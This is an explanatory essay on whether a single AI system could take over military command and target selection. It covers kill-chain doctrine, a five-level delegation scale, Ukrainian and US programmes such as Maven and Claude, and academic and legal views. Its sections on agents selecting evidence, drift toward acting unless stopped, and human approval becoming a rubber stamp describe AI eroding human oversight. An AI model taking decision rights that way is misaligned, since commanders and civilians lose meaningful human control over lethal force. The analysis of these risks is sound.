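# Could a single AI system take over battlefield command and target selection?

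## What battlefield command and target selection involve

Command and control (C2) means setting a military force's aims and directing and correcting what the force does to reach them. Target selection, or targeting, is the part of C2 in which staff decide which enemy vehicles, buildings, people or networks to act against, and by what means. People in headquarters do both, increasingly with shared software that combines sensor feeds, maps, weapons data and plans. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that goes further. In Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026, AI agents continuously scan military data and present commanders with options.

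### Command and control

Soldiers mostly use "command" and "control" together, but the words mean different things. NATO defines command as an authority "vested in a member of the armed forces" to direct, coordinate and control military forces, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025). Control is the narrower authority a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do, together with the responsibility for carrying out orders. On this wording, no software can hold command, however able it is, because software is not a member of the armed forces. But the definition does not specify who or what does the thinking behind a commander's decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) similarly separates who commands forces from how they do it, meaning the sensors, computers and radio links through which decisions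 travel.

*Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), by the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann, defines command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk. Pigeau and McCann proposed these definitions because they considered the official ones circular. In their example of firing a rifle, command is deciding when to pull the trigger and accepting responsibility for a hit or a miss. Control is watching where the shots land and correcting the aim. Under these definitions, an officer who relays an order unchanged is exercising only control, and a soldier cut off from the unit can still exercise command.

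Pigeau and McCann start from the assumption that "only humans command", and give two reasons for it. The first is that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, which could stop being true if machines become more capable. The second is that only humans accept responsibility for success or failure, which doesn't depend on ability.

Richard and colleagues use a plainer distinction, which is more useful here because it leaves open who performs either function. Command sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control modifies those conditions as the situation changes. For example, "Stop the missile attacks on the port by Friday, and risk no more than two aircraft doing it" is command, while moving a drone from one valley to the next is control.

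Command includes accepting risk, partly on behalf of others. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) describes an approach called mission command, in which a commander states the aim, delegates authority, and accepts the risk that subordinates take in trying to meet that aim. The Army's reason is that no single person ever knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them. Armies therefore already give people wide freedom of action within stated aims. A large part of the dispute over AI command is whether a single software system would have the same limits of knowledge and attention as a single person.

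### One target, from sighting to strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides targeting into deliberate and dynamic. Deliberate targeting is used when there is time to put the target into a plan. Staff study the enemy's systems, intelligence agencies check the evidence, and each candidate goes onto a target list, a restricted list (strike only under stated conditions or with permission) or a no-strike list. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the campaign, then approves a ranked list of targets. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late for this process. It has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), which soldiers call the kill chain. The wider targeting cycle repeats the same work across a campaign, with each assessment informing the next round of choices.

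Suppose a surveillance drone films a long eight-wheeled vehicle under trees, two hundred metres from a village. The vehicle may be a mobile missile launcher.

An intelligence team in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, sent the drone to an area where analysts expected launchers. Intelligence staff on the operations floor now judge whether the sighting deserves more attention. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), they can pursue the vehicle at once, pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep looking, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list.

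If the staff decide to pursue the vehicle, they turn other sensors on it, perhaps a radar satellite and an aircraft that listens for radio signals. Combining the sensors' reports into one account of what is where is called data fusion. The result appears on the common operating picture, the shared live map of friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians that the headquarters works from. By the end of this step, the staff need a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay within reach, such as forty minutes. From then on, somebody has to keep the vehicle in view. If the sensors lose it behind a ridge, the staff have to fix its position again, or even find it again first.

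The step that doctrine calls "target" is often the longest. Staff in the headquarters' combat operations division, which runs the current day's missions, confirm that destroying the launcher still serves the commander's objectives. They check that the strike complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may shoot. They compare the launcher's location with the no-strike and restricted lists, and analysts estimate the likely harm to people and buildings in the village. Specialists called targeteers work out which weapon would destroy the launcher, and other staff make sure that no friendly unit is in the way. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate, advises throughout, but the commander makes the decision.

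In this case the checks conflict. A large bomb is available in five minutes but would endanger the nearest houses. The aircraft carrying a smaller missile that would not endanger them is twenty-five minutes away, and the launcher may fire or leave before it arrives.

Even the no-strike check is not entirely mechanical. According to one national reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), an entry may be on the list for policy reasons alone, so striking it would not always break the law. A program that only matched coordinates against the list could not tell a hospital from a building that a government wants spared for policy reasons, unless someone had recorded why each was listed.

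Who approves the strike depends on what authority the joint force commander has delegated. The head of the air component may hold the authority for urgent targets and may delegate it to the director of the operations centre or the chief of combat operations. Some politically sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. An aircrew can also hold the authority, with set criteria for releasing a weapon.

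After approval, the order goes to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. The staff keep watching in case something changes, such as a bus pulling up. After the strike, sensors confirm whether the weapon hit, and analysts make a first estimate of the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that staff do not generally recommend a second attack based on this early information, though a commander may allow one after a confirmed miss.

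All this may have to happen in minutes. According to the U.S. Air Force, the risks of compressing the decision include friendly fire, harm to civilians, two units attacking the same target, and a poor choice of weapon or fuse. The number of people involved between sighting and strike already varied considerably before militaries added AI. For example, a single armed drone can be used to find, identify and strike a target, with much shorter coordination and approval.

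### What the software does, and what makes an agent different

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person then makes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon often compares such a system to the ride-hailing service Uber. Uber's algorithm matches riders with nearby drivers, and a military network would match targets with available weapons in much the same way. The analogy fits the matching well but the rest of the process poorly, because military targets, unlike passengers, may hide or send false signals about their location.

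Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, see AI moving from a tool inside individual weapons to a capability within planning and command. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the tasks that AI tools now assist with on the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting and command software. These include combining data from different sources, recognising objects, drafting courses of action (complete options for carrying out a mission), assigning weapons, estimating civilian harm and assessing strikes. Together they cover nearly every step in the launcher example. However, the degree of automation differs from task to task, so readers can tell little from the list about who makes the decisions.

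Most of the older tools do one thing. An image-recognition program, for example, labels a frame of drone video and gives a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.87". An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model with tools, memory and a goal, and it works through many steps without an instruction for each. In the generic design that Richard and colleagues set out, the model interprets information and selects the next action. It can call on tools such as a database search, a request to redirect a sensor or a link to another command system. Memory holds the current working context and often carries over from one shift to the next. A control loop calls the model, runs the tool that the model selected, returns the result and calls the model again. The loop can also split a task and assign the parts to further agents.

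Given the same frame of video, an agent could search the radio intercepts, request a radar pass, compare the vehicle with last week's sightings and draft three ways to strike it. The agent would then also be choosing the evidence. Richard and colleagues regard that as a shift in decision rights, because the choice of sources determines what information the commander can reason from, and it can happen without any formal decision to delegate. They also note that each step feeds the next, so variation accumulates and the same starting picture can lead to quite different outputs on different runs.

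### Five levels of delegation, and how far each one reaches

A five-level scale can describe how much of this work a force has handed over. The scale is a tool for analysis, not any military's official classification. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed the closest earlier scheme in 2000, which divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

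| Level | What the software does | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays joined data | Shows the video, radar and radio reports on one map; an analyst spots the vehicle |
| 2 | Detects and nominates possible targets | Flags the vehicle as a probable launcher; staff decide whether to pursue it |
| 3 | Recommends complete options from which a person chooses | Offers the bomb now, the missile in twenty-five minutes, or continued watching |
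| 4 | Acts unless a person objects | Announces the missile strike and carries it out if no officer stops it |
| 5 | Chooses targets and directs forces within aims set in advance | Has orders to protect the port; finds the launcher, diverts the aircraft, strikes, and turns to the next threat |

The widest gap on the scale is between levels 3 and 4, because if the responsible officer doesn't respond, whether busy, asleep or cut off from the network, a level 3 system does nothing and a level 4 system fires. At level 5, nobody has to be told about individual strikes, although people still set the aims and limits and can in principle change them.

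Each level applies to a task, so one product can operate at several levels. The same software might redirect drones at level 4 but only nominate targets for attack at level 2. Calling the whole system "autonomous" or "human-controlled" hides these differences.

The other dimension is scope, or how much of the war the delegation covers. The narrowest case is one weapon defending one ship. Automatic air-defence modes already combine high delegation with narrow scope, against a small class of incoming objects. Broader cases include a battery, a naval task group and the whole air campaign, and the broadest is a theatre of war, with land, sea, air, space and cyber forces together. Defending a ship is mostly a matter of recognising a threat in time, whereas a theatre commander has to decide which ship to leave less protected so that an attack elsewhere can succeed. The Congressional Research Service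 notes that militaries have traditionally delegated command separately within each domain, and that analysts ask who would decide across all of them.

"Taking over" battlefield command and target selection, then, means level 5 at wide scope in one system. A map that shows everything to everybody falls short because it delegates no decisions, and a thousand self-firing guns fall short because each has a narrow scope. The system could contain many agents rather than a single model, provided that a common control loop sets their tasks and settles conflicts between them. A person at the top would still set the aim of the campaign. The system would replace the subordinate commanders who now turn that broad aim into narrower ones and decide what to risk for each.

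Claims about progress towards that point usually rest on speed, which is the easiest thing to count. RUSI cites claims that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, a pace its analysts consider impossible for humans alone. That count doesn't measure how many of the targets were correctly chosen. In the same war, a US strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. A faster process using the same data would have led to the same strike sooner. RUSI's analysts call this a human error and hold that commanders and analysts remain accountable even when no person explicitly decided to strike.

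Authority has to be judged separately from speed and accuracy because it comes from an order, not from performance. The chief of combat operations may strike the launcher because a superior delegated the power to do so. A program would also have that power only if somebody entitled to grant it did so, whether its record was better or worse than the officer's.

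## Three views on whether one AI system will take over

Officials, scholars and lawyers disagree about whether a single AI system will choose targets and direct forces. The most confident expect a unified battlefield system within a few years and think the remaining work is mostly engineering. Many academics and officers expect AI to speed up staff work and people to remain in command. Critics of delegation accept that some of the technology may work, but argue that armies should still not let it decide.

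One person could hold all three views, believing that Ukraine will have such a network by 2031, that generals will command through it, and that letting it order strikes would be wrong. The official who made the boldest forecast also wants human commanders to keep making the decisions.

### One network within three to five years

That official is Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry set up in March 2026. In April, Tsvok told the Associated Press that AI could support a networked battlefield, with smart weapons working together under one assessment platform, and that this "could happen within three to five years". In June, he said in Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that AI systems would soon join into a single network overseeing the battlefield. He added that if the war continued, Ukraine and Russia would be fighting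 a "war of operating systems" in the next three to five years.

Tsvok uses "operating system" to mean software that recommends decisions at every level, from a single frontline unit to strategic command. Ukraine, whose military has around a million people, already has AI tools in its command systems. The new aim is to unite weapons and data along a 1,200-kilometre front into "one single living organism".

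Tsvok argues for joining everything because the side whose system has more data, and analyses it better, will gain the advantage. For example, a brigade that sees six fuel trucks has little to report, but a system that detects six opposite each of five neighbouring brigades may have found an offensive. He also wants Ukraine to decide faster than an enemy with more soldiers and money, which he describes as a matter of survival.

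Davidovic (2026) is a critic, but *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* contains much of the technical case for expecting such a system soon. It explains what AI agents add to older data-fusion software. Programmers had to give the older software its goals in advance, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter, so it could do little for a commander who says mid-operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. An agent built on a language model could take that sentence as its goal and search every available feed. It might find that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, then name the most likely truck and explain why. It could also work out that a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 probably come from one vehicle, where older software would need a rule written for that pair of sensors.

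The US government is paying for this. Davidovic cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, followed it with a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. The strategy and the prize show that the government wants such systems, but they don't show that it has them. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a command platform from the US company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons, has a language-model agent at its centre.

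Tsvok does not predict that an AI will take command. He told the Associated Press that the goal was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy", and he told Reuters that the system would make recommendations to human commanders. Making recommendations across a whole front is level 3 on the five-level scale of delegation. Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. However, Tsvok also said that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down, and he asked how people would keep up with the decisions that autonomous systems propose.

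He left that question open, and it has few possible answers. Ukraine could have the software wait for people and lose some of the speed it built the system to gain. Officers could approve recommendations in batches, with less thought for each. Or the system could act unless somebody objects, which is level 4. A military could get much of the way to an autonomous commander without planning to, by fixing one bottleneck after another.

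An essay in The Jerusalem Post describes a similar design, which it calls a "cognitive operational network". In headquarters, AI combines reports and drafts options, but the commander alone decides. At the front, machines already make small, urgent decisions, such as which route to fly or how to guide an interceptor in its last seconds. People set the mission, the boundaries, the rules of engagement, the conditions for aborting and the confidence the machine must reach before it acts. The essay adds that more and more decisions cannot wait for a person. A single network could therefore contain several levels of delegation at once, and the boundary between them could move without anyone replacing the network.

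Tsvok's forecast is hard to check because he named no milestones. A unified network could mean anything from a shared map with good recommendations to software that moves brigades. He also runs part of the programme, and Ukraine is seeking foreign money for it, so some optimism is natural. His interviews are good evidence of what Ukraine is trying to build but weaker evidence of when it will work, and they do not support a prediction that software will hold command.

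### Why cheaper prediction could make people more important

The best-known argument that AI will not replace commanders comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) start by observing that when a good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for instance, raises demand for butter. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so the data and judgment people use with it become more valuable. Both are scarcer in war than in commerce, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying on AI will make people more important to military power.

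*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by the same pair, defines these terms exactly. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so recognising an object in a photograph counts as prediction even though it concerns the present. Judgment means deciding how much different outcomes are worth. A full decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment and an action. In the case of the suspected missile launcher parked near a village, the drone video is data. The conclusion that the vehicle is probably a launcher and likely to leave within forty minutes is a prediction. Deciding how much danger to the nearest houses is acceptable in order to destroy it is a judgment that no amount of video can settle.

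Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue from history that each step in military automation has moved human work to other tasks. Armies first mechanised action, with vehicles and long-range weapons, and then automated much of their data collection, with sensors and digital networks. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit more precisely, but choosing and coordinating those strikes required more complex command. AI now automates part of the interpretation of that data, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human work to move again, towards deciding what to predict and how to act on the predictions.

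They don't claim that AI is useless in war, or that every task needs a person. They sort tasks by the quality of the data and by how easily people can state the goal:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal easy to define** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires on the wrong target |
| **Goal hard to define** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

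The objection here to automated target selection is mainly that the data is poor, and better sensors could weaken it. Automated command also suffers from poor data, but its goals are hard to define too, and more sensors would not fix that. The argument is therefore considerably stronger against an AI commander than against an AI that picks out tanks.

A 2022 release from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, describes Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks, which carry material around its mines. This is an easy case for AI because the company has good maps and plenty of predictable traffic data, and nobody at the mine is trying to make the trucks fail. People rarely need to step in unless a road is closed or blocked. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that in war, when a machine solves one problem well, the enemy will change the problem. The enemy may adopt tactics that were not in the training data, corrupt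 the data, or present targets that are morally harder to strike. Moving a launcher beside a clinic, for example, doesn't make an image classifier less accurate, but it makes the decision to strike much harder. For this reason they think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators expect it to make them faster.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has an important exception. When people can define the conditions for an action precisely in advance, one human judgment can govern many cases. They note that this encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top, with a commander giving orders and machines carrying them out, which is close to level 5. They believe war rarely permits this, because too many situations need a fresh judgment. Much of the disagreement about AI command is about how much of a subordinate's judgment a superior can write down before the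 battle.

The exception also limits what follows from their simplest claim. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the authors' own summary of the 2022 study in The National Interest, states that strategy and leadership cannot be automated. It argues that questions about national leaders' aims, resolve and risk tolerance have only human answers. Even if this is true, level 5 would leave the campaign's aim to a person and replace only the subordinate commanders, so the argument does not rule out a machine doing their jobs.

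AI has also advanced since 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay described nearly every impressive AI achievement as a triumph of prediction. Agents now divide an aim into smaller aims and reorder them as conditions change, which is some of the managerial work that the two described as a mixture of prediction and judgment. This may reduce how often a person has to supply a new judgment, though it does not give an agent values of its own. Lindsay allowed for this possibility in the Georgia Tech release, where he asked when people would automate judgment, or whether parts of it could not be automated.

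Their point about organisations has held up better. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that militaries adopting AI will probably build more formal institutions around it, which risks creating more administrative complexity than anyone can manage. An international relations scholar writing for Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the US military used Anthropic's language model Claude with the Maven system to find and rank targets in the war in Iran. The scholar credits decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people for making this possible, and thinks a weaker organisation could waste the same software.

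### What militaries have used AI for so far

Anthony King reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with more than 120 people in and around the American, British and Israeli armed forces. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he rejects the idea that machines are about to replace commanders and combatants. According to *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), Jacobin's review of the book, he also rejects the popular phrase "human-machine teaming" because it puts software on an equal footing with people. He instead finds decision-support systems for planning, targeting and cyber operations. He considers these tools transformational but thinks the people using them remain in charge.

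In an earlier article, *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) argues that armed forces have mainly used AI to process data, and that this has done more for intelligence and targeting than for autonomous weapons. The article's two cases are American help to Ukraine in 2022 and COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020, where the "targets" were not military. Comparing them makes sense if the hard part of targeting is finding the right people or places in a mass of records. The comparison is less useful for understanding how to direct forces against an enemy who responds.

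King's interviews are good for correcting exaggeration, because the people he spoke to work with the software and know what it does. They described something more modest than an AI general. But interviews for a 2025 book could not cover the 2026 Agent Network programme, and past use can't establish a permanent limit on AI's role. According to a review in India's World, King also studied how businesses had used recent AI, and concluded from this that armies would probably use it to assist people too and would be unlikely to hand over strategic decisions.

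In a short review of King's book, Alnajar finds an unresolved tension between King's argument and his own evidence from Gaza, where the Israeli targeting system Gospel raised the number of targets far above the earlier 50 to 100 a year. If software proposes targets much faster than analysts could, officers may keep final authority but have less time to use it. King could reply, correctly, that this is still formally decision support.

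Several former commanders make the same distinction as King. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026), the retired general Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls collecting far more information than his analysts could process, and for that reason favours using AI to help select targets. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, accepts AI that supports the kill chain but not AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

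Officers still working on doctrine say something similar. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, says that advantage will not come from "replacing military judgment with faster computation". But Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel, worries that confident-looking recommendations will lead staff to check whether the model's reasoning is coherent instead of challenging it independently. In his account, people's thinking narrows even though they stay in the loop.

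All these officers are describing how AI should be used as well as how it will be used. Their views show that the profession does not want to give up command, which is an obstacle to an AI commander. These views are weaker evidence about what the technology could do if a government ordered its use.

### What an agent takes over before anyone approves a strike

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, thinks that keeping a person in charge may already mean very little. She objects to language-model agents that fuse data, analyse intelligence or manage the battle where lives are at stake, but not to all military AI. She argues that four features that make these agents useful also make human judgment meaningless.

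An agent decides whether it has enough evidence, which sensor to use next and when to consult a person. A programmer can write a rule for when to ask, but a language model may still have to interpret the rule. The agent also interprets its evidence. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks, the agent may decide that the mismatch is important.

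The agent also works toward goals, which it breaks down itself. Given an order to maintain air superiority over one sector, it sets smaller aims for surveillance, identification and interception, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. Finally, its memory changes. It may rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later after retrieving a record that a similar radar pattern came before an ambush. An officer who sees only the new rating may not be able to tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

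In each case a choice moves from a person to the software. Davidovic describes two kinds of authority that move with it. One is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and the other is the right and obligation to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all proposals for governing military AI require some human judgment over the use of force, although they disagree about where and how people should exercise it.
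2. At a minimum, somebody's judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
3. Why a force struck one target and not another depends mainly on the intent behind the mission and on the data that identified the target.
4. When agents fuse the data and translate the intent into smaller aims, they process both.
5. Human judgment then no longer explains the outcome well enough, even if a person approves the strike.

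One objection is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent, and several policy proposals count this as human control. Davidovic agrees that a person need not make every decision, but she replies that an agent keeps changing its plans and memory after testing, so eventually neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains what it did.

Another possible answer is to have people supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this more seriously, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But an agent sifts too much material, in too many steps, for a person to follow in real time. The supervisor would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the material it was given. She leaves open whether it is enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents.

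A person usually approves the strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect. A police officer told the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the same type of gun, but left out an alibi supported by video. The officer's omission explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

The comparison is persuasive, but it shows where the argument needs support. Commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. Intelligence staff chose where to send the drone that found the launcher, and few would call the commander's approval meaningless for that reason. Davidovic can answer that people made those choices and that investigators can question them afterwards. That answer is fair, but it makes the conclusion a matter of degree. Human judgment still explains a good deal of the decision if an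 analyst can see which reports the agent discarded, reopen them and overrule it, but very little if the agent discarded ten thousand reports overnight and nobody could review them.

If Davidovic is right, the five-level scale can make a system look safer than it is. An agent that only combines data for display has the lowest level of authority over strikes, yet it may already have determined what the commander will believe. Requiring approval at level 3 might then protect people little more than allowing objections at level 4.

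Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic because agents are already in use in some form on battlefields and for similar work across many industries. She does not settle whether an ideal world would ban them. At least one developer, Anthropic, has refused to allow its AI in fully autonomous weapons, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Davidovic proposes that governments stop relying on human judgment as the central safeguard in places where it can't work. She says they should develop new tests, including tests of people and agents together, and build into the control loop limits that no language model has to interpret. She also says they should decide how far a person's judgment may be from the outcome, which depends on whether the purpose of that judgment is safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions.

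Davidovic's position is uneasy because she argues that armies cannot justifiably use these agents in lethal work under foreseeable conditions, then advises them on how to make that use less dangerous. But a ban that governments will not adopt protects nobody, and her advice would be useful even to someone who rejects her philosophical argument.

### Duties that the law of war gives to people

A separate argument against delegation rests on international humanitarian law, the law of war, and does not depend on how agents work. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires all feasible steps to spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the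 Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people affected by war, says that these duties belong to people.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases this partly on the wording of the law. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States are abstract, so the law has to work through the decisions of people, who must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the people using a system must comply with the law, not the system itself. A better system can help a commander meet this duty, but it cannot take the duty over.

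Some writers combine this with a claim about ability. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would require immediate human approval before a system designates or engages a target. They say that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, and that algorithms cannot "(yet)" do so. Progress in AI could therefore overturn their claim about ability, but not the ICRC's claim. Pigeau and McCann give two reasons for human command, flexible thinking and responsibility, and progress in AI could likewise overturn the first but not the second.

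The ICRC's reasoning becomes more restrictive as a system's scope grows. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after activation. In its view, each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This may be possible for a gun defending a ship from missiles, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and will still be one ten seconds later.

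In a theatre of war, by contrast, a truck that carried ammunition yesterday may carry a family today, and a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may be surrendering. No commander could assess every such case before switching on a system that will choose targets for a month across several countries. On this reading, level 5 at wide scope is close to unlawful however accurate the system is, because nobody can make the judgment the law requires.

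Governments don't have to accept all of this reading. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an "attack" and when one begins. A state might treat a system's entire operation as a single attack, so its commander would have a much looser assessment to make. The ICRC is also asking states for a new treaty, which would be less urgent if existing law settled all of this beyond dispute. The treaty would limit targets, duration, area and number of strikes, and prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

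The 2026 paper also leaves out decision-support systems, which are what Tsvok says he wants. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC accepts such systems if they support human decisions, and says that careful use could reduce civilian harm. It worries that an officer might launch an attack solely on the software's output and become a "human rubber stamp". SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart in practice. The same system could be either, depending on how much its users actually decide.

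### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts on the main points in dispute. Tsvok, the academics and the critics have not all addressed every point, so some entries give what a view implies rather than a forecast anyone has made.

| Disputed question | One network is coming soon (Tsvok) | AI will assist command (Goldfarb and Lindsay, King) | Armies should not delegate the decision (Davidovic, ICRC) |
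|---|---|---|---|
| Can one system join all the data? | Yes, along a whole front within three to five years | Partly; connecting systems creates new work, and enemies will corrupt the data | Perhaps, but an agent that joins the data also chooses what the commander sees |
| Can AI pick the right targets? | Increasingly, as it gains combat data | Where data is good and the goal is clear, until the enemy changes tactics | Accuracy helps, but a person must still judge whether an attack is lawful |
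| Can AI plan and direct operations? | It will recommend decisions from frontline units to strategic command | It will draft and compare options; people will define the mission and weigh the risks | It may plan well and still alter the commander's intent on the way |
| Can testing establish trust? | Use at the front will show what works | Results will lose value as the enemy adapts | Current tests do not suit agents whose plans and memory change in use |
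| Will human approval still matter? | Yes, but people may become the slowest part of the system | Yes, and more than before, because more predictions need more judgments | Often only in form, if an agent selected the evidence |
| What will slow adoption? | Connecting weapons, data and software | Shortages of good data, skilled people and capable organisations | Law and policy should, although a ban on agents is unrealistic |
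| What will military rivalry do? | Push both sides to build faster systems | Lead each side to attack the other's data and judgment, possibly prolonging wars | Increase the pressure to delegate without making delegation any more justified |

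## What the American and NATO systems do today

The US military already has much of what Tsvok wants for Ukraine. Its Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, provides a shared live picture of the battlefield with recommendations. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world or in a field such as space, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Two newer American projects go further. Agent Network has AI agents do more of the search for targets, and the $100 million drone prize concerns directing forces.

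### Maven as an operator meets it

The operator starts with a map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, 179 data sources fed that map in 2024, and the number has risen significantly since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven can combine sources such as drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the sensors produce data in custom formats that don't easily work together. Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places.

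Computer-vision models search the live video and images, and a yellow box appears around each possible target they find. In the launcher case, the box would surround the long vehicle under the trees. The operator then confirms or rejects the label. The models search first because there is too much imagery for people to review. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar.

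Once the operator selects the vehicle, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. The operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then choose one and order the strike on the same screen. The operator can then watch the result through the sensor feeds. CSIS takes this sequence from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which probably run more smoothly than real operations in a headquarters.

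Whoever sets the rule for ranking strike options has some influence over which one an officer chooses. For the launcher, a list sorted by time to strike would put the large bomb first, although it endangers the nearest houses and the slower missile does not. Maven shows civilian locations on the same map, but an officer in a hurry will read the top line of the list first.

Maven also works more slowly, from databases instead of live video. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that Maven cross-references classified and public sources to identify potential targets before and during a war. According to the article, Maven's three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. Staff still do other parts of the process. Planners, for example, turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the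 plan into orders for aircraft. The article adds that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

### What language models add

Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models. Palantir added these models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. From late 2024, the model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon is now replacing after a dispute over permitted uses.

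At its simplest, a language model lets an operator ask questions in plain language. An analyst might ask which of the week's launcher sightings were within two kilometres of a fuel depot, without knowing which databases hold the answer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and maps, described a more ambitious use to the journalist Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven*. He said that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision models, and can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action.

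Palantir's internal documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes three tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't write code build and test functions that run on a language model. Some of Maven's behaviour therefore now depends on what its users have built, so two headquarters with the same software may have different assistants.

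Published accounts differ on whether the language model helps to choose targets. Defense One, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. By contrast, Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined Maven and Claude system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with precise locations.

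These accounts may be compatible. If an officer asks for every missile battery in a province, the language model could retrieve records that other software and analysts had already created, without recognising any launchers itself. But if it also ranked the list, it would affect which targets the officer looked at first. The order would depend on how "strategic importance" was defined, and Klare does not say who defined it.

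According to Klare, the combined system can also review damage reports after a strike and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. Staff used to meet to nominate the next targets. People still approve the lists, but they no longer have to start each round of the targeting cycle.

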